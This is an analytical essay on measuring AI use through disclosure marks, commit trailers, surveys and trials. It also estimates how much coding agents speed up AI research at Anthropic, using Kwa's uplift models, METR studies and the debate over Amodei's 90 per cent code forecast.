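Contributors have a reason to remove marks of AI use when a project might reject their work for it. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 AI policies, mostly from popular open-source projects. They found that 14.9 per cent forbid AI-written code and 48.8 per cent require contributors to disclose AI use. Nobody knows how many contributors hide AI use from projects that ban it. One programmer predicts in *I am concerned about LLM code in Python* that people would ignore a ban and lie, but that is only an opinion.

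A few projects tell contributors to remove marks of AI use. Requests, a widely used Python library, accepts AI-assisted code but requires contributors to delete any co-author tag that names a language model and to take full ownership of every line. Analysts therefore can't infer anything about AI use from the absence of these tags in Requests.

The clearest documented case of hiding involves Lutris, a program for managing games on Linux. Its creator, who ran the project, said in March 2026 that he had removed Claude's co-author lines from his commits because he expected complaints, and wished readers "good luck" in working out which code was AI-generated. He put the lines back after users protested, according to GamingOnLinux's *Lutris now being built with Claude AI* (2026). The share of Lutris commits crediting Claude could therefore have fallen and risen again within weeks, even if he used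 Claude just as much throughout.

Asking contributors to disclose AI use seems to increase disclosure. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) compares 11 quantum computing projects with 8 mainstream scientific Python projects. The median quantum project had AI use disclosed on 0.43 per cent of its 2026 pull requests, compared with 4.56 per cent for the median mainstream project. But all eight mainstream projects ask contributors about AI when they open a pull request, and only three of the quantum projects do. If contributors disclosed AI use on 50 per cent of AI-assisted pull requests in the mainstream projects and 5 per cent in the quantum ones, both groups would be using AI on about 9 per cent of pull requests. These disclosure rates are invented, but the counts alone can't rule them out.

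### Authors of papers

Many people blame stigma for the low disclosure rates in journals. Avi Staiman, who runs an author-services company, writes in The Scholarly Kitchen that the researchers he trains mostly fear that editors or reviewers will hold AI use against them. He also reports a surge of requests to his company to "de-AI" texts. His evidence is informal and he has a business interest, but the requests show that some authors try to hide AI use.

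Linardon, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Conducting Eating Disorder Research in the Era of Generative AI*, surveyed 158 researchers anonymously and found more ordinary reasons for not disclosing AI use. Of the 110 who had used generative AI in their research, 75 had not disclosed it. These 75 could give more than one reason. 60 per cent said the use was too minor to be worth disclosing, 56 per cent thought disclosure unnecessary, and only 16 per cent were worried about how others would see it. The survey came from the leaders of a journal in the field, so some respondents may have chosen the more innocent answers.

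Larger uses also go unreported. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* cites a 2025 survey by *Nature* in which 17 per cent of mid-career researchers said they had used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it. Another 47 per cent said they had not done so but would be willing to.

Experiments give some support to authors who fear disclosing AI use. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, summarises 13 experiments that Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran with more than 5,000 people. Students trusted a professor 16 per cent less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less after the designers disclosed AI use. Investors trusted companies 18 per cent less when their advertisements disclosed it, so admitting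 to AI use does not always please investors. Milder wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text, did not prevent the loss of trust.

Trust fell even further when somebody else exposed the use of AI. The incentive to hide AI use therefore depends on the chance of getting caught. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does, someone who cares only about trust does better by staying silent whenever that chance is below 50 per cent. That chance is probably far lower for most uses of AI in research.

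Other experiments found no such penalty for research texts. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed 69 readers with machine-learning expertise three versions of a paper's abstract: one by its human authors, one by a language model, and the human version edited by a model. Readers who knew which was which rated all three higher than readers who had to guess. *Man vs. machine* tested AI-generated research blog content in eleven countries and also found that readers did not distrust AI text when they knew its origin. But readers of an abstract or a blog post have less at stake than a client or a student, and neither experiment tested peer review.

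The best test so far of how disclosing AI use affects review scores used AI reviewers, which conferences have begun to add to their review process. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and changed only the section on AI use. Six AI reviewers produced 23,652 reviews of the different versions. A statement that AI had helped with the writing, the code or the research made no significant difference to any reviewer's rating. When the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments and the authors had reviewed each step, three of the six gave significantly lower ratings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, for example, took off 0.48 points on a ten-point scale when asked only for a rating. All six gave lower ratings when the statement said that AI had done everything.

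Leysen and colleagues also simulated a conference where one AI reviewer accepts the best 27.4 per cent of papers. With Argon as the reviewer, otherwise accepted papers were rejected about 16 percentage points more often when their authors disclosed the agent's work than the reviewer's inconsistency would explain. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the difference was 18 points. A real conference uses several reviewers, and nobody seems to have run the same test on humans.

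If authors respond to such penalties, they will disclose minor uses of AI more readily than major ones, so disclosures will make AI's part in research look smaller than it is. Actual disclosures are consistent with this. Leysen and colleagues read 160 randomly chosen ICLR 2027 submissions, and 159 reported some AI help.

| Most that the AI did, according to the authors | Papers | Share of the 159 |
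|---|---|---|
| Writing, translation, literature search or figures | 61 | 38% |
| Code | 37 | 23% |
| Ideas, analysis or interpretation that the authors acted on | 37 | 23% |
| Research work done largely on its own | 24 | 15% |

These statements are some of the best public evidence on AI R&D automation. The 15 per cent figure is probably too low, because many statements use only the word "assisted", which could describe any amount of work, and the researchers put vague statements at the lowest level their wording allows.

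Authors also leave out what readers most want to know. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) reports that 109 computer scientists rated disclosure as more necessary for research design and analysis than for writing. Yet the disclosure statements in papers from two conferences most often mentioned polishing text and editing code. Stricter rules might not help, because they take up authors' time. *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* argues that requiring authors to publish every prompt could mean many hours of sorting through old conversations, and would push some honest authors to disclose nothing. AGMAI's recommendation to publish prompts could therefore produce better evidence, but from fewer authors.

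### Patent applicants and their opponents

Patent applicants have almost nothing to gain by mentioning AI, and they risk losing a claim if it turns out that no human conceived the invention. Rai's finding that only 4 of 135 patents from AI drug firms mentioned AI fits this motive but doesn't prove it, since drug patents rarely describe how the drug was discovered.

A company accused of infringing a patent has an incentive to exaggerate AI's part, because it can try to have the patent declared invalid by arguing that an AI system, and no human, had the idea. Patent owners can expect this, so they may emphasize what the humans did even in their private notes. If a case reaches court, each side will select the evidence that helps it win.

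### Mass-produced records

AI makes patents, papers and commits easier to produce, which can distort a count even if everyone is honest. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year and AI contributed to 200 of them, or 20 per cent. Then a few people use agents to write another 250 papers of little value. AI has now contributed to 450 of 1,250 papers, or 36 per cent, although the original 1,000 are unchanged.

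Some universities reward researchers for the number of papers they publish, and a programmer may want a long list of contributions to show an employer. These incentives could lead people to submit large amounts of low-quality AI-generated work, a problem best documented in open-source software. The policies that Hora and colleagues studied contain 188 countermeasures against low-quality AI contributions, including 91 threats to close pull requests with little or no review and 39 threats to ban users. One project, PocketBase, stopped accepting pull requests from newcomers because of what its maintainers called "LLM spam".

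An analyst can reduce the problem by counting only accepted work, such as merged pull requests, granted patents and peer-reviewed papers. This delays the count, and it works only if reviewers keep the same standards as submissions increase. Accepted work can also come mostly from one person. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* found that half of all 2026 commits in one scientific software project had an AI disclosure, but a single maintainer made 1,107 of those 1,145 commits. Reporting the share of active contributors who disclosed AI use, alongside the share of commits, would show this concentration.

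### Correcting a marked share

If an analyst can estimate how often real uses of AI go unmarked and how often marks are false, a short formula corrects for both. Let

- *u* be the share of records in which people really used AI,
- *r* the recording rate, or the share of those records that carry a mark,
- *f* the share of records made without AI that carry a false mark, and
- *d* the marked share, which the analyst observes.

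True marks make up *ur* of all records and false marks (1 − *u*)*f*, so

*d* = *ur* + (1 − *u*)*f*, and therefore *u* = (*d* − *f*)/(*r* − *f*).

For example, suppose that programmers used AI for 200 out of 1,000 commits. A quarter of these, or 50, have a trailer, and so do 8 of the other 800 because of a faulty default setting. The analyst therefore finds trailers on 58 commits, or 5.8 per cent. With *r* = 25 per cent and *f* = 1 per cent, the formula gives (5.8 − 1)/(25 − 1), or 20 per cent, which is the true share. This is the same correction as for classifiers of code, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

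In Nesbitt's data, the marked share rose elevenfold, from 0.48 per cent in August 2025 to 5.32 per cent in July 2026. If there were no false marks and the recording rate rose from 5 to 20 per cent over the same period, AI use grew less than threefold, from 9.6 per cent (0.48/0.05) to 26.6 per cent (5.32/0.20). The two recording rates are assumptions, but a rise is likely, since some programmers had probably switched to Claude Code from tools that add no trailer.

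False marks matter most when true marks are rare. If 0.3 per cent of the commits made without AI had a false mark in each month, the August estimate would fall from 9.6 to 3.8 per cent, but the July estimate would fall only from 26.6 to 25.5 per cent, making the growth almost sevenfold. An analyst who ignores a small number of false marks can get a reasonable figure for the latest month and still be badly wrong about the trend.

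A steady recording rate matters more than a high one for measuring trends. If there are no false marks, growth in use equals growth in the marked share divided by growth in the recording rate. If the recording rate stays at 5 per cent and the marked share doubles, use has doubled, even though 95 per cent of uses leave no trace. If the recording rate rises from 40 to 80 per cent and the marked share doubles, use has not changed.

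A new disclosure rule can make counts from different years hard to compare, as happened at ICLR. Mohapatra and Pruthi found an AI statement in 64 per cent of submissions to ICLR 2026. For 2027 the conference made the statement mandatory, and nearly every paper in Leysen and colleagues' sample reported AI help. Some of the increase may reflect greater use of AI, but the new rule would have raised the number even if authors had worked exactly as before.

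### Ways to estimate the recording rate

Anonymous surveys ask people whether they used AI and whether they disclosed it. In Linardon and colleagues' survey, 35 of the 110 AI users (32 per cent) had disclosed their use. The share of AI-assisted papers that disclose AI use is probably lower, because someone who disclosed it in one paper out of ten still counts as a discloser. The ratio reported by He and Bu, one disclosure to 40 papers, implies a rate of only 2.5 per cent, although it covers only writing help. A better survey would ask about each respondent's most recent paper.

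The method assumes that respondents are honest and resemble the people who made the records. *Randomised response* can make honesty easier. Researchers ask each person whether they used AI without disclosing it. The person secretly flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands on heads, and tells the truth if it lands on tails, so nobody else can tell whether a particular "yes" is an admission. If 60 per cent say yes, about 50 points come from the coin. The other 10 come from the half who flipped tails, so about 20 per cent of people used AI without disclosing it.

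Surveys can also show that people record some uses of AI more often than others. About 51 per cent of Linardon and colleagues' respondents had used AI for proofreading and 29 per cent for analysis code. In the BMJ study, 5.0 per cent of manuscripts disclosed help with writing and 0.06 per cent disclosed AI-written code. Relative to use, authors disclosed writing help almost 50 times as often as code. The comparison is crude, because the two studies cover different years and fields and many papers need no new code. But the gap is so large that analysts should not apply the recording rate for writing help to AI's use in research tasks.

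With **tool logs**, analysts don't have to rely on people's memory. The maker of a coding agent may be able to list the commits that contain its agent's work, and an analyst could then count how many carry a trailer. If 300 of 1,000 do, the recording rate for that tool is 30 per cent. This assumes that the logs are complete, the matching is accurate, and users who share their logs with the company mark their work as often as other users do. The rate would not apply to other tools, because their default settings differ. An AI developer could do this most easily for its own employees, but there seems to be no published example.

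**Audits** take a random sample of records, including unmarked ones, and find out how people made them. Suppose 5 per cent of a project's commits are marked as involving AI. An auditor interviews the programmers behind 100 marked commits and 300 unmarked ones, looks at their session logs, and finds that AI had a part in 98 of the marked commits and 60 of the unmarked ones. The estimated share of all commits involving AI is then 0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.20, or about 24 per cent, and the recording rate is 4.9/23.9, or about 21 per cent. Because the sample includes only 300 unmarked commits, the 24 per cent estimate has a margin of error of roughly four percentage points either way.

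Audits are the best of these methods because they also measure false marks. But they assume that the auditor can discover the truth and that people who refuse to answer are like those who agree. De Bie received only 33 replies for 152 papers, so answers from the rest could easily have changed the result.

Comparing two independent detectors can show how much both of them miss. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by catching, tagging and releasing some and then counting the tags in a second catch. Suppose that, out of 10,000 commits, trailers identify 500 as AI-assisted, a classifier identifies 800, and 200 are on both lists. Trailers therefore caught a quarter of what the classifier found (200/800). If they also caught a quarter of all AI-assisted commits, there are 2,000 in total, or 20 per cent of all commits.

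This works only if neither detector raises false alarms and the classifier is equally likely to catch AI commits with and without a trailer. Both conditions are doubtful for code. If half of the classifier's 800 commits were false alarms, the true total would be 1,000 instead of 2,000. The classifiers that Horikawa and colleagues tested also relied heavily on long commit messages. If agents that write long messages also tend to add trailers, the two lists will overlap too much and the total will come out too low. The researchers trained these classifiers on commits they had labelled by their marks, so the classifiers may be worst at recognising the kinds of commits that never carry one.

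### Reporting a range

Even without a good estimate of the recording rate, the marked share sets lower limits. If there are no false marks, use and the recording rate must each be at least as high as the marked share, because neither can exceed 100 per cent. The table shows what Nesbitt's two figures imply at different recording rates, again assuming no false marks.

| Recording rate | Use in August 2025 | Use in July 2026 |
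|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 10.6% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 26.6% |
| 10% | 4.8% | 53.2% |
| 5.32% | 9.0% | 100% |

An analyst who finds recording rates from 10 to 50 per cent plausible could write: "AI marks appeared on 5.3 per cent of commits in July 2026, so programmers probably used AI on 11 to 53 per cent of them." That range is wide, but readers who disagree with the assumed rates can substitute their own.

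Growth is harder to estimate if the recording rate could have been anywhere in that range in each month. Use could have grown as little as 2.2 times (from 4.8 to 10.6 per cent) or as much as 55 times (from 1.0 to 53.2 per cent). Limiting how much the rate could have changed narrows the estimate. If the rate did not fall and at most doubled, use grew between 5.5 and 11 times, whatever the rate was at the start. Evidence about new default settings and disclosure rules can support such a limit even when nobody knows the rate itself.

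The analyst should also report how much the recording rate would have to change to explain the whole trend. Nesbitt's figures would require an elevenfold rise, for example from 5 to 55 per cent. A rise that large across thousands of repositories in less than a year is hard to believe, so programmers almost certainly did use AI more. A marked share that rises from 4 to 6 per cent would require only a 1.5-fold change, which one new default setting in a popular tool could cause.

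## From code output to research speed

Estimating research speed from a count of AI-written code requires a model of how much the code contributes to research and what else limits how fast research goes.

### Why the AI-written share says so little

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, 20 on code and 20 on everything else, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. She starts using a coding agent, which writes 80 per cent of her code, and she spends 4 hours writing the rest. If she also spends 14 hours instructing the agent and reading and fixing its code, the week's work takes 38 hours instead of 40, and she is 1.05 times as fast. If this takes only 2 hours, with the agent still writing 80 per cent of the code, the same work takes 26 hours, and she is 1.54 times as fast.

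If a researcher spends 20 hours writing code and 20 hours on other work, an agent that wrote all of her code instantly and needed no supervision could only double her speed, because the other work would still take 20 hours. Under what computer scientists call Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that don't get faster limit how much the whole process can speed up.

Staff reports also show a gap between use and speed. In an early survey by Anthropic, employees said they used Claude in 60 per cent of their work and that it made them 50 per cent more productive. If Claude had done that 60 per cent without taking up any of their time, they would have been 2.5 times as productive. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

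Code output is more informative. If the researcher above did the same kind of work twice as fast, she would produce twice as much code. Anthropic reports an eightfold rise, which means either that researchers have changed how they work or that the new code is worth less than the old.

### Kwa's estimate

In his July 2026 note, Kwa works out what the eightfold rise implies for researcher uplift. He defines an uplift of 2 as AI being as useful as making every researcher twice as fast at everything, including thinking and writing. That speedup is worth more than having twice as many researchers, because some steps have to happen one after another.

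His simplest calculation uses the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs. Let *β* be the share of their time that researchers spent on code before they had AI. Then

research output = (code)^*β* × (other work)^(1 − *β*).

If AI multiplies the amount of code by *M* and the amount of other work stays the same, the uplift is

*U* = *M*^*β*.

With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, *U* is the square root of 8, or about 2.83. An eightfold rise in code is three doublings, and each doubling raises research output by about 41 per cent.

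The result depends heavily on *β*. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable, and he says he is very unsure of it. If researchers spent 40 per cent of their time on code, the uplift would be 2.30, and at 60 per cent it would be 3.48. The formula gives an uplift above 2 only if researchers spent more than a third of their time coding.

Kwa also assumes that AI helps only with code, which makes the estimate too low. If AI made the other work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would be 3.22.

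### Substitutes or complements

The Cobb-Douglas function fixes how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. In reality, code and other work might be *complements*, like left and right shoes, so that more of one is nearly useless without more of the other. Or they might be *substitutes*, because a researcher who can test twenty ideas with little effort may not need to think as hard about which to test.

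To cover both cases, Kwa uses a more general function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES). It has one more parameter, *σ*, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. At *σ* = 0 researchers need the two in fixed proportions, *σ* = 1 gives the Cobb-Douglas function, and higher values mean that the two are closer to interchangeable. If *g* is the factor by which AI multiplies the code a researcher produces per hour of coding, and researchers always divide their time in the most productive way, then

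*U* = [*β* *g*^(*σ* − 1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1/(*σ* − 1)) and *M* = *g*^*σ* / *U*^(*σ* − 1).

Nobody outside Anthropic knows *g*, and nobody knows *σ*. But for any assumed *σ*, the known value *M* = 8 determines *g*, and therefore *U*. The table gives Kwa's results for *β* = 0.5.

| *σ* | Code per hour of coding (*g*) | Time spent coding with AI | Uplift (*U*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
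| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

At *σ* = 0.5, extra code is of limited use, so researchers cut their coding time from 50 to 17 per cent of the week and spend the time they save on other work. To produce eight times as much code in that time, they must code about 23 times as fast with AI. At *σ* = 2, extra code is more valuable, so they raise their coding time to 83 per cent and need to code only 4.8 times as fast to produce the same amount. The uplift in research speed is about the same in both cases, because the larger coding speedup applies where extra code is less valuable.

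The match is so close partly by luck. Kwa shows that the effect of *σ* nearly cancels out when *M* is close to *e*² (about 7.4). If code output reached 20 times the old level, the same formulas would give an uplift between 3.4 (at *σ* = 0.5) and 6.0 (at *σ* = 2). The method will therefore become less precise if Anthropic's code output keeps growing.

The eightfold figure also limits how strongly code and other work can complement each other. If research needed them in fixed proportions, total code could at most double, as in the example of the 40-hour week. Kwa finds it hard to believe that researchers now code more than 23 times as fast, or spend less than 17 per cent of their time on code, so he concludes that *σ* is at least 0.5. His conclusion holds only if researchers divide their time well. Someone who is sure that thinking and experiments limit the research could conclude instead that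 Anthropic's staff write more code than they should.

### When AI helps less with important code

AI probably speeds up throwaway scripts more than code in which a mistake could ruin an expensive experiment. Kwa therefore also models low-stakes and high-stakes code separately, assuming that the speed-up on high-stakes code is only the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code. If researchers used to spend half of their coding time on each kind, AI would have to make them 22.6 times as fast at low-stakes code and 2.8 times as fast at high-stakes code to explain the eightfold output, and the uplift would be 2.49.

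The figure would be 2.33 if low-stakes code used to take up 90 per cent of coding time, and 2.66 if it took up 30 per cent. Kwa considers shares below 30 or above 90 per cent implausible. In this model, eight times as many lines are worth only 5.4 to 7.1 times as much as the old code.

### Objections to the estimate

All of these models treat a new line of code as equal to an old line of the same kind, which is wrong if the new code is wordier. Kwa roughly corrects for this by a factor of 1.83, and the model with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of only 1.84 to 2.08. Code may also get wordier the faster researchers produce it, because at very high speeds they have no time to read it and cut it down.

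Another problem is code that works but barely matters. Kwa argues that such work must still have some minimum value. If AI makes a task 25 times as fast, a sensible researcher will do it only if it is worth at least 4 per cent as much as core coding that would take equally long by hand.

That limit still leaves room for a large correction. If half of Anthropic's new lines are worth only a tenth as much as the others, useful code has risen 4.4-fold, about the same as after the correction for wordiness, and the Cobb-Douglas uplift is 2.1. With both corrections, useful code has risen 2.4-fold and the uplift is about 1.55. In the CES model, extra code is already worth less and less, so applying the full correction there may count some of the same effect twice.

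People may also spend time on code because they enjoy it. Suppose researchers now spend 70 per cent of their time coding. If they chose that split to get the most research done, the CES model gives a *σ* of 1.5 and an uplift of 2.86. But suppose *σ* is 1, so that an even split would still be best, and they code more because agents are fun to use. Their other work then falls to 60 per cent of its old level, and the uplift is the square root of 8 × 0.6, or 2.19. Anthropic could measure how its staff spend their time, but that alone would not show which explanation is right.

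Kwa concludes that the uplift from coding agents at Anthropic is probably above 2, with about 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. He says that others at METR disagree, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did.

Kwa quotes only one colleague, Nate Rush, who finds an uplift of 2 for a single researcher plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from one measure. Rush reckons that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, real code output has grown only about 2.5-fold, and "the argument falls apart". Kwa's Cobb-Douglas formula would then give an uplift of 1.58. Rush also worries more than Kwa about whose code the eightfold figure covers. If the largest gains went to people who don't do research, Anthropic's research has sped up by less.

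Rush's objection is strong. Kwa writes that the uplift could be below 2 only if wordiness, barely useful code or badly spent time had very large effects, but his own correction for wordiness already lowers the estimate to about 2. A moderate amount of low-value code would lower it further, although help with work other than coding would raise it again. The eightfold figure therefore supports an uplift of roughly 1.5 to 3, and 2 is not a firm minimum.

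### From one researcher to the whole programme

Researchers who work faster also want to run more experiments, and these need computing power. To get from uplift to research speed-up, Kwa takes a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

research speed-up = *U*^0.55 × *C*^0.45,

where *C* is the growth in computing power for experiments. The exponents add up to 1, so twice the researcher speed and twice the computing power would double the pace. To isolate AI's effect, one keeps *C* at 1. An uplift of 2.83 then gives a speed-up of 1.77, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of 3.52.

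The exponent for labour is a judgement, and Greenblatt considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible.

| Labour's exponent | Speed-up from an uplift of 2.83 | Uplift needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.37 | 10.1 |
| 0.55 | 1.77 | 3.5 |
| 0.7 | 2.07 | 2.7 |

Kwa's simplest estimate would mean that AI had already doubled the pace of research at Anthropic if we use the highest of these exponents, and increased it by about a third if we use the lowest.

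This formula covers AI research, such as finding better training methods. AI systems also improve because companies train them with more computing power, and faster researchers don't speed that up. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to research and one-third to larger training runs. An uplift of 2.83, which makes research 1.77 times as fast, would then make overall AI progress 1.51 times as fast (2/3 × 1.77 + 1/3). Doubling the speed of overall progress would take an uplift of about 5.3.

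Research can speed up by much more than AI assistance accounts for. Kwa estimates that computing power triples each year, which by the same formula multiplies research effort by about 1.6 a year. If computing power grew eightfold over two years while uplift reached 3.52, research would go 5.1 times as fast, but AI assistance would account for only a doubling.

### What Anthropic says about its pace

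In April 2026, Anthropic gave its own estimate in the system card for Mythos Preview, the safety report it published with the model. It estimated that the fourfold uplift its staff reported made overall progress less than twice as fast, because promising ideas need testing at scale, which takes computing power. In the June system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic described the acceleration as "well short of" a sustained doubling due to AI, and as concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement. (Kwa dates this wording to the April card.)

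Kwa's estimate doesn't contradict these statements, because he estimates uplift while Anthropic estimates the speed of progress. Arguably, 1.51 is the figure to compare with Anthropic's, since the company refers to the overall pace of its AI progress. That would be a large acceleration, though one could call it well short of a doubling.

The two sides disagree about how much uplift it would take to double the speed of progress. Anthropic estimated in April that it would take an uplift of around 40, about ten times what it had observed. Greenblatt's figure is 5.3, and he understands that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would give about 8. By his formula, an uplift of 40 would make progress more than five times as fast, although he trusts the formula only for increases below about 30-fold. Anthropic has not published the calculation behind its estimate, so outsiders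 can't tell why the estimates differ.

Anthropic combines its models' scores on many tests into one capability index. By April that index was rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the company split the trend. Anthropic interviewed human researchers and attributed the faster rise to their advances. Staff had also made several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. When Anthropic checked, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than staff had first thought, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

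The company also argued that any acceleration before April would have come from earlier models and so did not count against Mythos Preview. Greenblatt replies that this is backward, because if weaker models had sped up research, a stronger one should speed it up even more.

Later models have not continued the jump. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 places the model slightly above its predecessors but on the same trend as the others since Mythos Preview. Anthropic still found no sustained doubling due to AI, though its August 2026 risk report had noted early signs of possible acceleration. Anthropic warns that its indicators lag and could miss a very recent change.

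It also believes that its staff's use of AI has been key to keeping up the current rate of progress. A steady rate doesn't show that AI contributes little, because research problems may be getting harder and AI may be making up the difference.

Anthropic rules out a dramatic acceleration mainly because its models can't yet replace its researchers, especially senior ones. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found a gap in an earlier version of this argument, because AI systems could speed up research enormously by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis, even if people still chose the direction.

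### Trials and surveys

The estimates so far rely on models and on Anthropic's own data. METR tested the effect of AI on programmers more directly. In its trial from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent.

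This trial is the best evidence that code output can mislead. If Kwa's factor of 1.83 and the extra time apply to the same tasks, then per hour, developers with AI produced roughly 1.5 times as much code but finished 16 per cent fewer tasks. But the trial is weak evidence about uplift in 2026, because it tested much weaker models, at a time when Anthropic's code output had only begun to rise.

A repeat of the study with better tools started in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original developers now took 18 per cent less time with AI, or were about 1.2 times as fast, and the new ones took 4 per cent less. Both results are consistent with no effect. METR (2026) considers the data unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger.

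The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours each without it but 2 with it. AI cuts her total from 80 hours to 44, so she is 1.8 times as fast. If she keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, it will show no effect.

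Timing tasks also became harder because some developers ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was running, and could not say how long each task had taken.

METR then ran a survey, which can include people who refuse to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, it asked 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 87 software engineers, how much AI had changed their speed and the value of their work. The median answer for speed was a factor of 3. METR asked about value in three differently worded questions, and the median answers ranged from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 2.

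Speed and value differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a scientist spends 10 per cent of her week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and works as before the rest of the time. Her week's work would have taken 3.9 weeks without AI (0.9 + 0.1 × 30), so by that measure she is 3.9 times as fast. But if the website hardly matters, the value of her week has barely changed. Kwa's models are meant to correct Anthropic's eightfold figure for this effect.

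Even the answers about value may be too high. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, and people with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who know how badly developers judged their speed in the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see the finished work of two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain.

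Agent logs have similar limits. In another study, METR used a language model to estimate how long the work in 5,305 Claude Code sessions from January 2026 would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to about 13 across the seven METR staff members who ran the sessions. METR treats these factors as a rough upper limit on uplift. For one person whose work METR checked, about 47 per cent of the estimated hours were for tasks they would not have done without AI.

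The table below applies Greenblatt's formula to the main estimates, using his exponent of 0.55 and his split between research and larger training runs. METR's survey covers workers at many organisations, while the other estimates are about Anthropic.

| Estimate | Researcher uplift | Research speed-up | Speed-up of all AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, value of work | 1.4–2.0 | 1.2–1.5 | 1.1–1.3 |
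| Greenblatt's own guess, April 2026 | 1.55 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Rush's figures in Kwa's formula | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Kwa, two kinds of code, corrected for wordiness | 1.8–2.1 | 1.4–1.5 | 1.3 |
| Kwa, two kinds of code | 2.3–2.7 | 1.6–1.7 | 1.4–1.5 |
| Kwa, Cobb-Douglas | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic's staff | 4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

METR suspects that the staff's own estimate was too high, according to comments in Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 system card. Without that estimate, the uplift estimates range from 1.4 to 2.8, but AI progress as a whole is only 1.1 to 1.5 times as fast. Letting labour's exponent vary from 0.3 to 0.7 widens the range for AI progress to between 1.1 and 1.7. An eightfold rise in code output is therefore compatible with anything from a barely noticeable to a very large change in the pace of AI progress, though probably not with a doubling by mid-2026.

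## Using the records in forecasts, and designing better ones

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. When the six months were up, people disagreed about whether he had been right, mainly because he had not said whose code he meant or how to count it.

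### Judging the 90 per cent prediction

That autumn Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether AI now wrote 90 per cent of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei narrowed the claim to "many teams", but journalists mostly repeated his first statement.

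Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (October 2025) disputes Amodei's claim. Its estimates are rough because they come from his public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic's staff. The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction for the whole industry. Claude gave it an F and estimated from industry surveys that AI wrote 20 to 25 per cent of the code that reached production.

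| Reading of "90 per cent of code" | AI's share in autumn 2025 | Had it come true? |
|---|---|---|
| Lines merged on some Anthropic teams | About 90% | Yes, for a minority of teams |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Nearer 90% than 50% | Possibly |
| Lines merged across Anthropic | About 50% | No |
| Production code in the whole industry | 20–25% | No |

A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but the real industry figure would have to be about four times the summary's figure for the prediction to be correct.

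Redwood Research had to write its own rule for which code to count before it could judge the prediction, and by that rule the prediction was wrong. It counted code from the sort of work that Anthropic's employees do or might otherwise have done, measured mostly by what goes into the company's repositories. This included code that people would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for viewing an experiment's results. Redwood left out code that models generate during training, synthetic data, and probably scripts that nobody merges.

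Amodei had also given a range of dates without a probability. Redwood Research took him to mean about a 65 per cent chance within six months, which leaves 35 per cent for what happened. It estimated that its own forecast would have beaten his by a little over one *bit*, meaning it gave the outcome slightly more than twice the probability he did. Something with a 35 per cent chance happens about one time in three, so this miss alone is weak evidence that Amodei forecasts badly. Redwood Research was more concerned that he had called the prediction true.

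Sceptics expected the merged-code version of the forecast to come true 9 to 15 months after it was made. In May 2026, 14 months after the forecast, Anthropic put Claude's share of merged code at more than 80 per cent. Unless the share was well above 80 per cent, even the sceptics' range was slightly too early.

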